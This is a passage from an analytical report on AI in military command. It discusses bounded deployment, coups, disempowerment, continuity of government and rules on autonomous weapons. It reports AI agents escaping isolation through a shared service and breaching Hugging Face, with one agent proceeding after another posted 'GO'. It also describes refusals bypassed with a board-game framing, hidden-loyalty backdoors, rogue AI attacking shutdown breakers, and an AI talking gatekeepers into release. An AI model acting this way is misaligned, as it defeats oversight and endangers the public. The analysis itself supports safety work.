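Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" for critical infrastructure, in which engineers limit an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage it could cause, while still letting it do useful work. The 2026 incidents suggest how each of these limits could fail.

The first limit is on permissions. The supply agent might be allowed to book lorries but not to create accounts. It should also have its own credentials, because when agents share a login, staff cannot easily tell which one took an action, or block one without blocking the rest. OpenAI had given many of its test workloads the same credentials for the shared service, and stopped doing so for new workloads after the July outage.

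Thapa and colleagues also want agents to use tools through an intermediary, separate software that checks each requested action against fixed rules before carrying it out. Isolating the agent's network from others limits the harm if that check fails. OpenAI had isolated its agents too, but they all needed the same service to install software, and that service gave them a way out. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that controls should be independent of one another, the usual remedy for a common-cause failure.

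Human approval is more practical when it covers only the actions that matter most. If 60 of the supply agent's 3,000 nightly actions could seriously affect a battle, the two officers could examine them all in an hour and a half. Someone has to define those actions in advance, though, and the agent might divide one large movement of fuel into many small ones that don't require review. The approval must also reach the agent through a channel that other agents cannot write to, because otherwise any of them could forge it by posting "GO".

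Rollback lets staff return a system to an earlier state, for example by restoring the previous day's timetable. It cannot recover fuel that lorries have burned or withdraw a message that the enemy has read. Actions with irreversible effects like these are the best candidates for human approval.

Monitoring has to catch what these limits miss. OpenAI now requires software that monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during tests and training with tools. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight, and a future incident may look different.

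OpenAI also now says that, for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the test continued because staff were unsure. An agent that acts every ten seconds would still take another 180 actions in half an hour. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems, which suits a company's tests better than a military headquarters, where an enemy could trigger false alarms.

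Thapa and colleagues write about civil infrastructure, and it is unclear how far armed forces apply the same limits. The public argument between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about the purposes a model may serve. News reports on it do not specify which accounts and permissions AI agents hold on military networks, how many of their actions an officer reviews, or who may switch them off during an operation. After its own failure, OpenAI is setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A military headquarters would need to settle both questions before giving an agent login credentials.

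## AI systems in place of the people who carry out orders

An AI agent can also endanger lawful command by doing what its commander wants, because it may carry out orders that the people it replaced might have refused.

### How subordinates check their leaders

Suppose a president tells the army to close parliament. This requires a general to pass on the order, staff officers to plan the routes, drivers to bring the troops, and soldiers to stand at the doors. Any of them can ask for the order in writing, work slowly, warn a journalist or refuse. The president can replace one general who refuses, but probably not a whole battalion in one night.

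A leak takes only one person. If everyone who knows of a plan has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, a plan that needs 2,000 people will almost certainly leak, while one that needs 20 has about an 18% chance of leaking. The 1% is invented, but the two group sizes are those of the Iraq-war targeting cell and the team that matched it by using Maven software.

South Korea came close to this example on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* describes how lawmakers and others blocked the troops. The Assembly voted to lift martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited that vote to the resistance of citizens and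 to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

In February 2026 a Seoul court found the deployment unlawful and ruled that Yoon had led an insurrection, according to JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison* (2026). Michigan Public's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) calls the attempt poorly planned and says he was likely to appeal. Boston 25 News reported that the same court tried seven former military and police officials accused of enforcing the decree, including the former defence minister. The soldiers' reluctance was therefore only one reason the attempt failed, and some of their superiors had cooperated. But the Assembly needed only a few hours, and soldiers who worked slowly helped give it that time.

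People also stop orders that are dangerous but not plainly unlawful. In June 1999 Russian troops reached the airport at Pristina, in Kosovo, before NATO's peacekeepers. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, wanted the runways blocked to keep out Russian reinforcements. Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, the British commander of the peacekeepers, refused and told Clark that he would not start a third world war for him. The British government supported Jackson, and nobody blocked the runways.

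Soldiers have obeyed many criminal orders, so human refusal is an unreliable safeguard. The possibility of refusal still forces a leader to consider whether people will obey.

### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power with very little human support. The paper is about future systems more capable than humans in most fields. AXRP's interview with the lead author, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), starts with how people stage coups without AI.

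Their argument begins with armies and ministries giving the work of soldiers, analysts and officials to AI systems, perhaps for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed. A plotter then needs fewer people to cooperate.

Somebody also has to decide whose orders the new systems follow. A head of state could openly insist that they obey him personally. The head of an AI project could build in a hidden loyalty, a disposition to serve a particular person that the system conceals until it is useful. Military robots with a hidden loyalty might pass every security test and then take part in a coup once the army deployed them. Developers use AI to help build later models, so a secretly loyal model might also pass its loyalty on to those models.

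The remaining danger is that a few people in a company or government might have exclusive access to a system far better than any other at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They could spend months using it to gain power before any troops moved.

A plotter may not need all of these advantages. A president who already commands an automated army needs only its personal loyalty, but a company executive has no army and would have to rely on secrecy or exclusive access. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, a forum essay, argues that the American president and the Chinese general secretary could most easily use AI to seize permanent power, because they already hold so much of it. It adds that anyone else who wanted power would naturally try to persuade or subvert them. Those others could include a foreign state or a rogue AI.

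### Which humans keep control

In a coup where AI systems carry out the orders, every system might do exactly what its user wanted, so there would be no loss of control in the usual sense. The chain of command would work perfectly, and the order would pass authentication even though it was unlawful.

A promise that "humans retain control" would be true whether an army obeyed an elected government or a coup plotter. Chin and colleagues argue that one has to ask who is in control. The premise of human command is about legitimate leaders, so any promise based on it has to specify which humans will command and what law limits them.

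The plotter might not keep control for long either. A reader of the essay by Davidson and colleagues pointed out in a comment that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and cannot easily use humans to control it at the same time. This would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. The subordinates the plotter removed because they might refuse him could also have switched the machines off.

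### A state that needs its citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over their government without anyone plotting against them. Voting is the visible way citizens influence a state. The paper suggests that the state's dependence on its citizens may matter more, and that people overlook this dependence because they have never lived without it.

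States need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to administer the law. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this need helped make governments more responsive. A state that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of South Korea, an autocracy where such investment helped produce a democracy two generations later.

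Rulers of rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens because they need less tax from them. They can also use this income to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth, taxes on the profits of the systems' owners might work like oil revenue.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. They can refuse particular orders, and they might overthrow the government, or stand aside while others did, if it badly mistreated the people from whom it recruits them. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a state stop a protest before it grew. In Seoul, such surveillance could have kept the crowd from gathering outside the Assembly, and automated forces could have replaced the soldiers who hesitated.

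Ministers could end up with only nominal control of a state that no longer depended on them or their voters, even if no government wanted this. A government that kept people in jobs that software did better might fall behind its rivals, and automated officials would be attractive because they don't take bribes or build up power bases. Companies that profited from automation could use the money to influence politics, which would make it harder for voters to slow the process. Ministers might still sign every law, but AI systems would draft the laws and advise ministers on what existing law meant.

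### RAND's model of human agency

If each step in this process seems reasonable, people need some way to notice how far it has gone. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND paper by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), proposes one using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that would stop being decisive if it lost any member.

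They suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The example below applies these ideas to the rule, discussed earlier, that any two of three officers can authorise a launch. It does not describe any real force.

| Who holds the three votes | Minimal coalitions | Fewest humans who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Officers A, B and C | A and B; A and C; B and C | Two |
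| Officers A and B, and one AI system | A and B; A and the AI; B and the AI | One |
| Officer A and two different AI systems | A and either AI; the two AIs | None |
| Officer A and two copies of one AI that always agree | The AI alone | None |

The rule requires two votes in every row, so an inspector who checked only the rule would find nothing wrong. Officer A still has a vote in the last row, but it can no longer affect the outcome.

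Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI reduces human agency. Humans can lose their places in a decision, AI systems can gain places, or AI systems can influence which options reach the humans who decide. They call the third agenda control, and it would not appear in the table. For example, the general at the river was the only person who could approve an attack, but software had chosen the three plans in front of her. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests signs to watch, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task one system handles.

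The model has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux describes this as AI systems being in control and gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse it:

- The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back.
- People might have lost the skills to use it.
- Removing AI from so many organisations would be very costly and complicated.

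The mathematical definition also fits a dictator with an obedient automated army. His coalition would consist of one human, so counting humans is not enough to distinguish lawful command from a coup.

The model provides terms for measuring the problem, but it does not show how quickly agency is disappearing or how much military authority AI systems now hold. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that researchers build tests for this, and RAND is developing "agency audits" to examine how a new AI model might affect human decision-making. Auditors could count formal votes fairly easily, but they would find it harder to measure informal influence, such as a general's habit of accepting whatever his software ranks first.

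### How much would have to be automated

A coup plotter would not have to automate a whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene. Whether the units that guard the capital are automated might therefore matter more than how much of the army is.

Those units would still need people for a long time to fuel, arm, repair and transport the uncrewed vehicles, and each of those jobs gives a person a chance to refuse. No army is publicly known to have a unit that could occupy a parliament without human soldiers. Twenty people with Maven can propose targets but cannot hold a building, so AI's main effect on refusal at present is to reduce the number of people who can object to an air strike.

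The forum essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that mass-produced smart weapons could make a state's military strength independent of its popularity, and that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at. It also expects that individual hackers and saboteurs will still be able to disrupt large systems, even if governments can ignore mass protests. This would leave some check on rulers, but a few skilled saboteurs would represent the public much less well than an army of conscripts.

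Rival agencies provide another check. Many countries divide armed power between an army, police forces and intelligence services, and a plotter who controls one has to defeat the others or persuade them to stay out. Automating the army alone would leave this check partly in place. But if all the agencies used the same AI model, a hidden loyalty in that model could give a plotter control of them all at once, a common-cause failure.

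Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more generally that accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that they describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although people throughout history have organised, fought over new technologies and changed how others used them. For example, officials might strike before software replaced them, or voters might elect a government that banned automated police.

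This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that it would weaken as the pressures from companies, culture and the state reinforced one another. Timing seems to matter most, because a strike by soldiers or tax officials works only while the state needs them. People would therefore have to resist before the danger was obvious.

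Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval caused by the expectation that very powerful AI is coming. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Similarly, generals who expected a president to replace them with loyal machines might move against him while they still could, even if he had no such plan.

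### Three remedies and what they cost

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set and enforce rules against using their systems for coups. One way to do that is to build systems that refuse clearly unlawful orders. Present models refuse some requests, but the refusals are fragile. Touchent got around several of them by presenting a nuclear decision as a board game, and in the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated but went ahead when another told it "GO". A plotter inside a government or an AI company might also be able to retrain a model that refused, but would need help from technical staff, who could refuse too.

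They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. As a hypothetical example, suppose the suppliers really are independent and each has a 5% chance of having sold a system with a hidden loyalty.

| Arrangement for three armed services | At least one service compromised | All three compromised |
|---|---|---|
| All buy from one supplier | 5% | 5% |
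| Each buys from a different supplier | 14% | 0.01% |

Using three suppliers, one for each service, makes it far less likely that a plotter captures every service's AI systems, but nearly triples the chance that at least one service has a disloyal system. This is probably a good trade if the other two services can stop the compromised one, but it would be a bad one for nuclear weapons if a single compromised service could launch them alone. Three suppliers also cost more, and their systems may not work together well. They also give less protection against a plotter capturing all the systems if all three build on the same underlying model.

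Audits try to find hidden loyalties before deployment. Testing the system's behaviour may not reveal them, because a system that acts on its loyalty only after receiving a secret phrase might pass millions of tests. Auditors would have a better chance if they could inspect the training data and the records of who changed the model, but companies restrict that access for commercial reasons and armed forces restrict it for security. Every update could need a new audit. Any AI tools the auditors use could need auditing too, since they might share the loyalty the auditors are looking for.

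### A system that can refuse

Any AI system that can refuse an unlawful order can also refuse a lawful one. This is another case of the always/never problem, in which carrying out an order also depends on the system's assessment of whether the order is lawful.

Suppose an automated force refuses 99% of unlawful orders but also refuses 1% of lawful ones. If it receives 10,000 orders a year and one of them is unlawful, it will refuse about 100 lawful orders, and only about one refusal in a hundred will be correct. Commanders would soon want a way to override refusals, and a president planning a coup would use it to get unlawful orders carried out.

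The law may also be unclear when the order arrives. South Korean presidents can declare martial law, and the criminal court took more than 14 months to rule on Yoon's use of that power. An automated unit outside the Assembly would have had minutes to judge whether its orders were lawful. In war, an enemy could exploit the same uncertainty by forging evidence that a military target was a hospital. If the supplier decided which orders counted as unlawful, it would gain some control over operations, which is close to what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic's restrictions.

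Narrow rules would be more predictable than a general instruction to obey the law. Engineers could, for instance, forbid automated units to use force against the national legislature. But if gunmen took the legislators hostage, the rule would stop the units from carrying out a lawful order to rescue them. Narrow rules would also fail to block orders like Clark's at Pristina, which Jackson resisted because of what it might lead to.

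Refusal is safer if the system may only decline to act, report the order to someone outside the commander's control, such as a judge or an officer of the legislature, and wait. It could not act against the commander or prevent people from switching it off, since a machine with those powers could do great harm if it misjudged the law or if a rogue AI took it over. Declining still carries risks, because a plotter might arrest the judge, or the judge might be unreachable in a real emergency.

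The harm caused by delay depends on the order. A missile defence battery that waits an hour to fire is useless, but waiting an hour to send troops into a parliament will usually do little harm and may preserve constitutional government. Governments could therefore let automated systems fire promptly at incoming missiles, but require outside approval before those systems use force against the country's own citizens or institutions.

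Governments could also keep human soldiers for the jobs where an unlawful order would do the most damage, such as guarding the capital, controlling crowds and detaining people. Similarly, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in military decisions, and that organisations preserve the expertise needed to take decisions back from AI. Human units would be slower and more expensive, and would put soldiers at risk. To work as a check, they would have to be strong enough that a president could not overpower them with automated units.

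## Fallback command when normal systems fail

Soldiers and officials can carry out a lawful order, or refuse an unlawful one, only if orders still reach them. Continuity of government is the set of arrangements that keep lawful leadership working after a country loses leaders, buildings or communications. The United States built most of its arrangements during the Cold War, when planners expected the loss to come from a nuclear bomb, which everyone would notice. But an intruder who alters data inside a network may leave every screen and telephone running, so officials may never realise they should switch to their fallback.

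### What each fallback protects against

If an American president dies, the vice president takes over. The Presidential Succession Act of 1947 puts the Speaker of the House next in line, then the Senate's president pro tempore, then the cabinet in a fixed order. One cabinet member stays away when the others gather for the State of the Union address. Britain has no such list. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care in April 2020, he asked the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, to stand in for him where necessary. Neither system helps if the leader is healthy but deceived. A convincing false report of a president's death could also leave two people giving orders in good faith.

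Alternate command posts take over when headquarters buildings cannot be used. NORAD keeps one inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and civil leaders can move to Mount Weather in Virginia. From 1961 to 1990, the Strategic Air Command kept a command aircraft, known as Looking Glass, in the air around the clock. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, now gives the president a flying command post with its own radios and shielding against electromagnetic pulse, but its staff still depend on outside sensors to know what is happening on the ground.

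Governments also need fallbacks for data. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases in a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg that has much the same legal protection as a diplomatic mission. The copies would survive an invasion of Estonia. But if they update automatically, an intruder's false entries will reach Luxembourg, so the government also needs older copies that nobody can change.

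The US cybersecurity agency CISA runs services that put officials' telephone calls ahead of the public's on crowded commercial networks. These services work only while those networks are working. CISA also coordinates a group of shortwave radio stations that can pass messages over long distances without the commercial networks.

| Fallback | Main purpose | Value if every screen works but the data are false |
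|---|---|---|
| Succession | Replacing a dead or incapacitated leader | None |
| Alternate command post | Surviving the loss of a headquarters | Little, if it receives the same data |
| Airborne command post | Surviving the loss of ground headquarters | Some, because the crew can drop suspect links |
| Priority calls | Getting through crowded networks | None, and they could speed up a false order |
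| Couriers | Avoiding lost or monitored networks | High, if the recipient knows the courier |
| Manual operation | Replacing failed control equipment | High, if staff read instruments on the spot |

Couriers are slow, and an enemy can follow them, as the CIA followed one to Osama bin Laden. They can also be very effective. In Millennium Challenge, a 2002 American war game, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sent orders by motorcycle so that nobody could intercept them. His forces sank 16 American warships in the simulation, which the organisers later refloated.

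### How fallbacks have performed

The attacks of 11 September 2001 tested American command while most of the government was intact. The 9/11 Commission found that President Bush, aboard Air Force One, had trouble keeping a line open to Washington. Vice President Cheney relayed authority to shoot down hijacked airliners. Officers at NORAD's north-eastern headquarters did not pass it to the fighters over Washington and New York because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it, but leaders in Washington believed those pilots had orders to fire. Other fighters took off from Andrews Air Force Base at the Secret Service's request, outside the military chain of command, and their pilots had permission to fire.

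Manual operation has a better record. In December 2015 hackers took over control screens at three Ukrainian electricity distributors, opened circuit breakers and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also disabled control equipment and flooded a call centre with calls. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. This response depended on having field crews, and the SANS Institute and the industry group E-ISAC, which analysed the attack, warned that more heavily automated grids might find manual recovery harder.

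Two civilian failures show how a backup can fail along with the system it is meant to replace. The shipping company Maersk kept records of its network on about 150 servers, which copied one another so that any of them could replace another. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped them almost simultaneously. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that one copy in Ghana survived because a power cut had already disconnected it, and that employees flew the data to Britain. In 2022 the Canadian company Rogers lost its network for more than 12 million customers, and its engineers struggled to reach their own equipment because their management system ran over the same network.

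Written continuity plans can look better than they are. When GAO examined 34 plans from American agencies in 2004, the number of functions listed as essential ranged from three to 399. An agency with 399 essential functions has not decided which to protect first. Agencies have since rewritten those plans.

Exercises are more demanding when they include false information or an active opponent. In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had utility crews restart a blacked-out test grid on Plum Island, off New York, while a team of hackers kept attacking it. DARPA was developing instruments for crews who could not trust their ordinary displays. Armed forces also practise without satellites or radio. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, and naval helicopters have practised dropping written messages onto ships in bean bags. These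 skills would let a ship find its way and receive an order, but a fleet coordinating its air defences needs far more information than dropped messages can carry.

### Authority given in advance

Pre-delegation lets subordinates act alone if nobody can replace the leader or restore contact in time. President Eisenhower authorised it for nuclear weapons in 1957 and approved detailed instructions, which a few senior commanders received in 1959. The declassified instructions, published by the National Security Archive, allowed these commanders to answer certain attacks with nuclear weapons if there was no time to reach the president or his lawful successor.

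Eisenhower worried that an officer lower in the chain of command might do something foolish. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a commander facing a large Soviet action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if communications failed at either end. In October 1968 President Johnson revised standing instructions that had called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if an attack killed the president or left him unreachable. The old instructions would have applied even if only one country had attacked or the attack was accidental. The American government does not disclose whether any such authority remains in force.

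Britain handles the same problem with letters of last resort. Each new prime minister writes identical letters to the commanders of the four nuclear-armed submarines, who keep them sealed in a safe. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened, so their contents stay unknown. The prime minister's options reportedly include telling the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join an ally's forces or to use their own judgement. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one test of Britain's survival is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting, but the government has not published the full list of checks. Prolonged silence from London was strong evidence of destruction when only bombs could cause it, but a cyberattack might now silence broadcasters and naval transmitters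 while ministers are still alive.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand". In a test in November 1984, a command rocket broadcast a launch order in flight and an intercontinental missile launched in response. The system entered service in 1985, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed and was on duty. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, and the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* both describe leaders switching it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch. The popular claim that Perimeter fires without any human decision has much weaker support. Hoffman reports that the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Outsiders can't check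 how Russia configures Perimeter today.

Iran provided a recent case of pre-delegation in conventional war. After an American and Israeli attack killed its supreme leader in 2026, an Iranian strike hit a port in Oman. NDTV's *"Oman Not Our Choice"* reports that the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, disowned the strike and said military units were "independent and somehow isolated", acting on general instructions given in advance. He added that the government had told its forces to choose targets carefully, which suggests that contact was not wholly lost. NDTV also cites an Associated Press report that his account could be an excuse meant to calm Iran's neighbours. *Chaos in Iran's chain-of-command, questions swirl over who really controls Tehran* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that, months later, competing diplomatic and military actions still left doubt about who was directing the response. A victim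 of such a strike cannot easily tell whether the government lost control of the unit or ordered the strike and is lying about it.

Pre-delegation reduces an enemy's reason to attack the leadership, since killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation. The risk depends on how often contact fails for other reasons. In a hypothetical example, accidents cut off a commander once in ten years and an attack destroys the government once in 1,000 years. If losing contact is enough to give him authority to retaliate, he will receive it in 100 accidents for every real attack. If sensors must also report nuclear explosions, and they do so falsely in one of every 1,000 accidental outages, he will receive it in ten real attacks for every accident. An attacker who could both cut the link and feed the sensors false data would remove that protection.

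### Disconnect or carry on

In an AI emergency, designers must also have decided what machines should do when orders stop. A design is fail-safe if a fault leaves it in the least dangerous state. On a train, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* applies the idea to circuit breakers for AI and argues that a compromised breaker should leave the system disconnected. Otherwise, a rogue AI could keep itself running by attacking the breaker.

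An aircraft cannot stop safely in the air, so its designers have to make sure it keeps operating after a fault. Power grids and hospitals similarly need to keep operating. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline closed its fuel pipeline after criminals attacked its business computers with ransomware. The attackers had not reached the equipment that controls the pipeline, but it stayed shut for about five days and petrol stations across the south-eastern United States ran out of fuel.

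If machines disconnect when communications fail, an attacker can cause an outage by cutting communications. If they keep running instead, they may continue doing whatever the attacker has already made them do. Disconnection seems right for a data centre that trains AI models, where a lost day costs money but can be made up, and continued operation seems right for a water pump. Many systems fall between these cases, and engineers can sometimes combine the two approaches. A data centre might cut its outside connections but keep its power on, which contains the AI and preserves the records investigators will need. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until people have verified that the threat has gone.

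### A message nobody can verify

At two in the morning, an emergency centre in a region of two million people loses contact with the capital. Twenty minutes later the duty director gets a text on her satellite phone, apparently from the national crisis staff. It says a rogue AI is running in a data centre outside the city and she must shut down the regional power grid by three. She has no code to check the message against, and nobody answers when she calls back.

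An officer who receives a message with a deadline after her other lines go dead can infer little from the silence. A rogue AI might have cut the lines, but so might someone who wanted her to believe a forged message. The deadline is equally ambiguous, because a forger would invent the kind of deadline a real emergency would have.

She can do nothing, have technicians unplug the data centre's outside connections, or shut down the grid. In the table, which uses invented units, a real rogue AI causes 1,000 units of harm if nobody acts.

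| Action | Cost, whether or not the message is true | Harm prevented if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Unplug the data centre | 2 | 600 |
| Shut down the grid | 150 | 900 |

Unplugging the data centre is worthwhile if the chance that the message is true exceeds 2 ÷ 600, or about 0.3%. Shutting down the grid is better than doing nothing if that chance exceeds 150 ÷ 900, or about 17%. But compared with unplugging the data centre, shutting down the grid causes 148 more units of harm and prevents only 300 more, so it is the best choice only above 148 ÷ 300, or about 49%. If the director compared it only with doing nothing, she might black out the region at 20%, when unplugging the data centre would be the better choice.

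If the AI has already spread, so that unplugging the data centre would prevent only 100 units of harm, shutting down the grid becomes the best choice once the message is about 19% likely to be true. Gruetzemacher proposes a related rule, that no one should use a containment measure until the damage from the incident roughly matches the damage the measure would do. Neither calculation helps much if the director has no idea how likely the message is to be true.

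She should also ask which choice leaves her able to receive another order. Without power, mobile-phone masts run down their batteries, hospitals switch to generators, and engineers have to restart power stations in sequence. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal began around midday, and Spain needed until about four the next morning to restore its transmission grid, even though nobody was deliberately obstructing the work. She could reconnect the data centre far sooner if the message turned out to be false.

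A sensible order would be to unplug the data centre at once, send an official there by car, and then call a neighbouring region by shortwave radio. The official can ask the operators what is running and inspect the machines. Someone should check beforehand that the ambulance service does not depend on the same building. These steps might take the director past the deadline, and the delay would cause some harm if the message was true.

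In January 2018, a Hawaii state employee mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the public a false alert of an incoming ballistic missile. Communications were working, but officials still needed 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. A region would handle a similar failure much more easily if it had already prepared a sealed code card, a list of systems it may disconnect without permission and a draft cancellation.

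### Authorisation that software cannot forge

Some proposals try to make certain orders impossible for any AI to fake. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, start from limits in computation, information theory and physics that apply to any machine, however intelligent. They call the building blocks based on these limits "primitives". Protocols set out how the primitives work together, practices keep them usable by people, and a threat model states exactly what the attacker can do.

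In one illustration, Alice and Bob want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. AIvan might find a stored key, so they keep keys offline. It might pick up stray signals from their equipment, so they shield the equipment with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. They adopt encryption that should resist quantum computers, and finally a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, every possible message of that length is equally likely, so no amount of computing power can reveal which one Alice sent.

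A one-time pad keeps an order secret but does not prove that it is genuine, which usually matters more to a commander. If AIvan knows the message is "STOP" and can alter it in transit, it can change the characters so that Bob decodes "MOVE", without learning the key. Alice and Bob would need a separate authentication code, which can also use a one-time secret key and leave AIvan almost no chance of forging it.

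Gruetzemacher builds on this work in his proposals, described earlier, for robots that need regular permission from humans and for power stations with a physical off switch. If each permission lasts a day, a rogue robot can keep operating for up to a day, and a robot that is working properly will stop if communications fail for longer than that. Shorter permissions stop rogue robots sooner but also let briefer communication failures stop working ones. The robot also needs a clock that nobody can set back, because otherwise its permission might never expire.

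An attacker who cannot break the code can still try to persuade the person who holds it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat humans as side channels, or routes around a protocol, but argue that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection. They suggest requiring several people to approve an action or splitting a secret among them. If an AI has an independent 20% chance of persuading each of five keyholders, and any three can authorize an action, it succeeds about 6% of the time. If each keyholder can be reached 80% of the time, a legitimate order gets the three approvals it needs about 94% of the time.

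Those figures assume that the AI has to persuade people to break the rules. Extra keyholders add little if the same forged evidence leads them all to approve an order in good faith, so they need separate sources of information as well as separate keys. In informal games in the early 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky played a captive AI guarded by a single gatekeeper and talked some gatekeepers into releasing him, though others refused. He kept the conversations private, so others can learn little from his methods.

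Human attackers have already bypassed some of the barriers on the list. Stuxnet, for instance, reached isolated equipment at Natanz. This counts against the claim in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank paper from IAPS, that governments can thoroughly air-gap nuclear command systems against disabling cyberattacks. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present reliable protection as a hypothesis for engineers to test and don't promise perfect containment. They expect layered barriers to slow an attacker and make people more likely to notice the attack. Replacing controls across a country's power stations and robots could take years, and the hypothesis will matter little if dangerous systems arrive before the new hardware does.

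### Surviving long enough to decide

During the Cold War, submarines that could survive a first strike gave leaders less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, since they could retaliate later. Yarynich defended Perimeter on similar grounds. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War rivalry. Frelinger and Mueller fear that states will race recklessly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, if they expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage.

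Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can get through the transition without disaster and keep its leaders' options open. They do not propose slowing AI down or winning the race. They are concerned with the wider rivalry, but resilience also matters for command, because a government that can lose a data centre, a satellite or a week of network service without collapsing has less need to pre-delegate drastic powers or obey an unverified message. A resilient AI industry is not enough to achieve this, since a country could protect every data centre it owns and still have a health minister who cannot reach a hospital.

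Smith and colleagues report that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises also wanted more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before a crisis. Jackson (2026) makes an economic case for such spending in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He expects AI accidents to become normal and argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge. His policy options cover individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and every level of government, which suits an emergency where the regional director may be the most senior official anyone can reach.

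## Laws and international commitments on human control

A resilient government has time to let people decide, but only laws, military directives and agreements between states can oblige it to do so. Most texts on military AI concern either the use of autonomous weapons or the launch of nuclear weapons, and their wording differs more than news reports suggest.

### The American rule on autonomous weapons

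The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must make sure that commanders and operators of such weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

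That standard does not require a human to approve each strike. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who interprets it as requiring broader human involvement in how, when, where and why forces use a weapon. For example, a commander could study a stretch of sea, conclude that only enemy warships are there, and release a weapon that picks its own targets for the next hour.

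The directive requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or prompt an operator for more input. Operators must have clear procedures for switching off its functions. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are exempt from these approvals, as are supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment.

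The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. Targeting software such as Maven therefore seems to fall outside it, although it may influence far more strikes than any single autonomous weapon. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, which also makes the directive's boundary hard to draw.

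### The waiver

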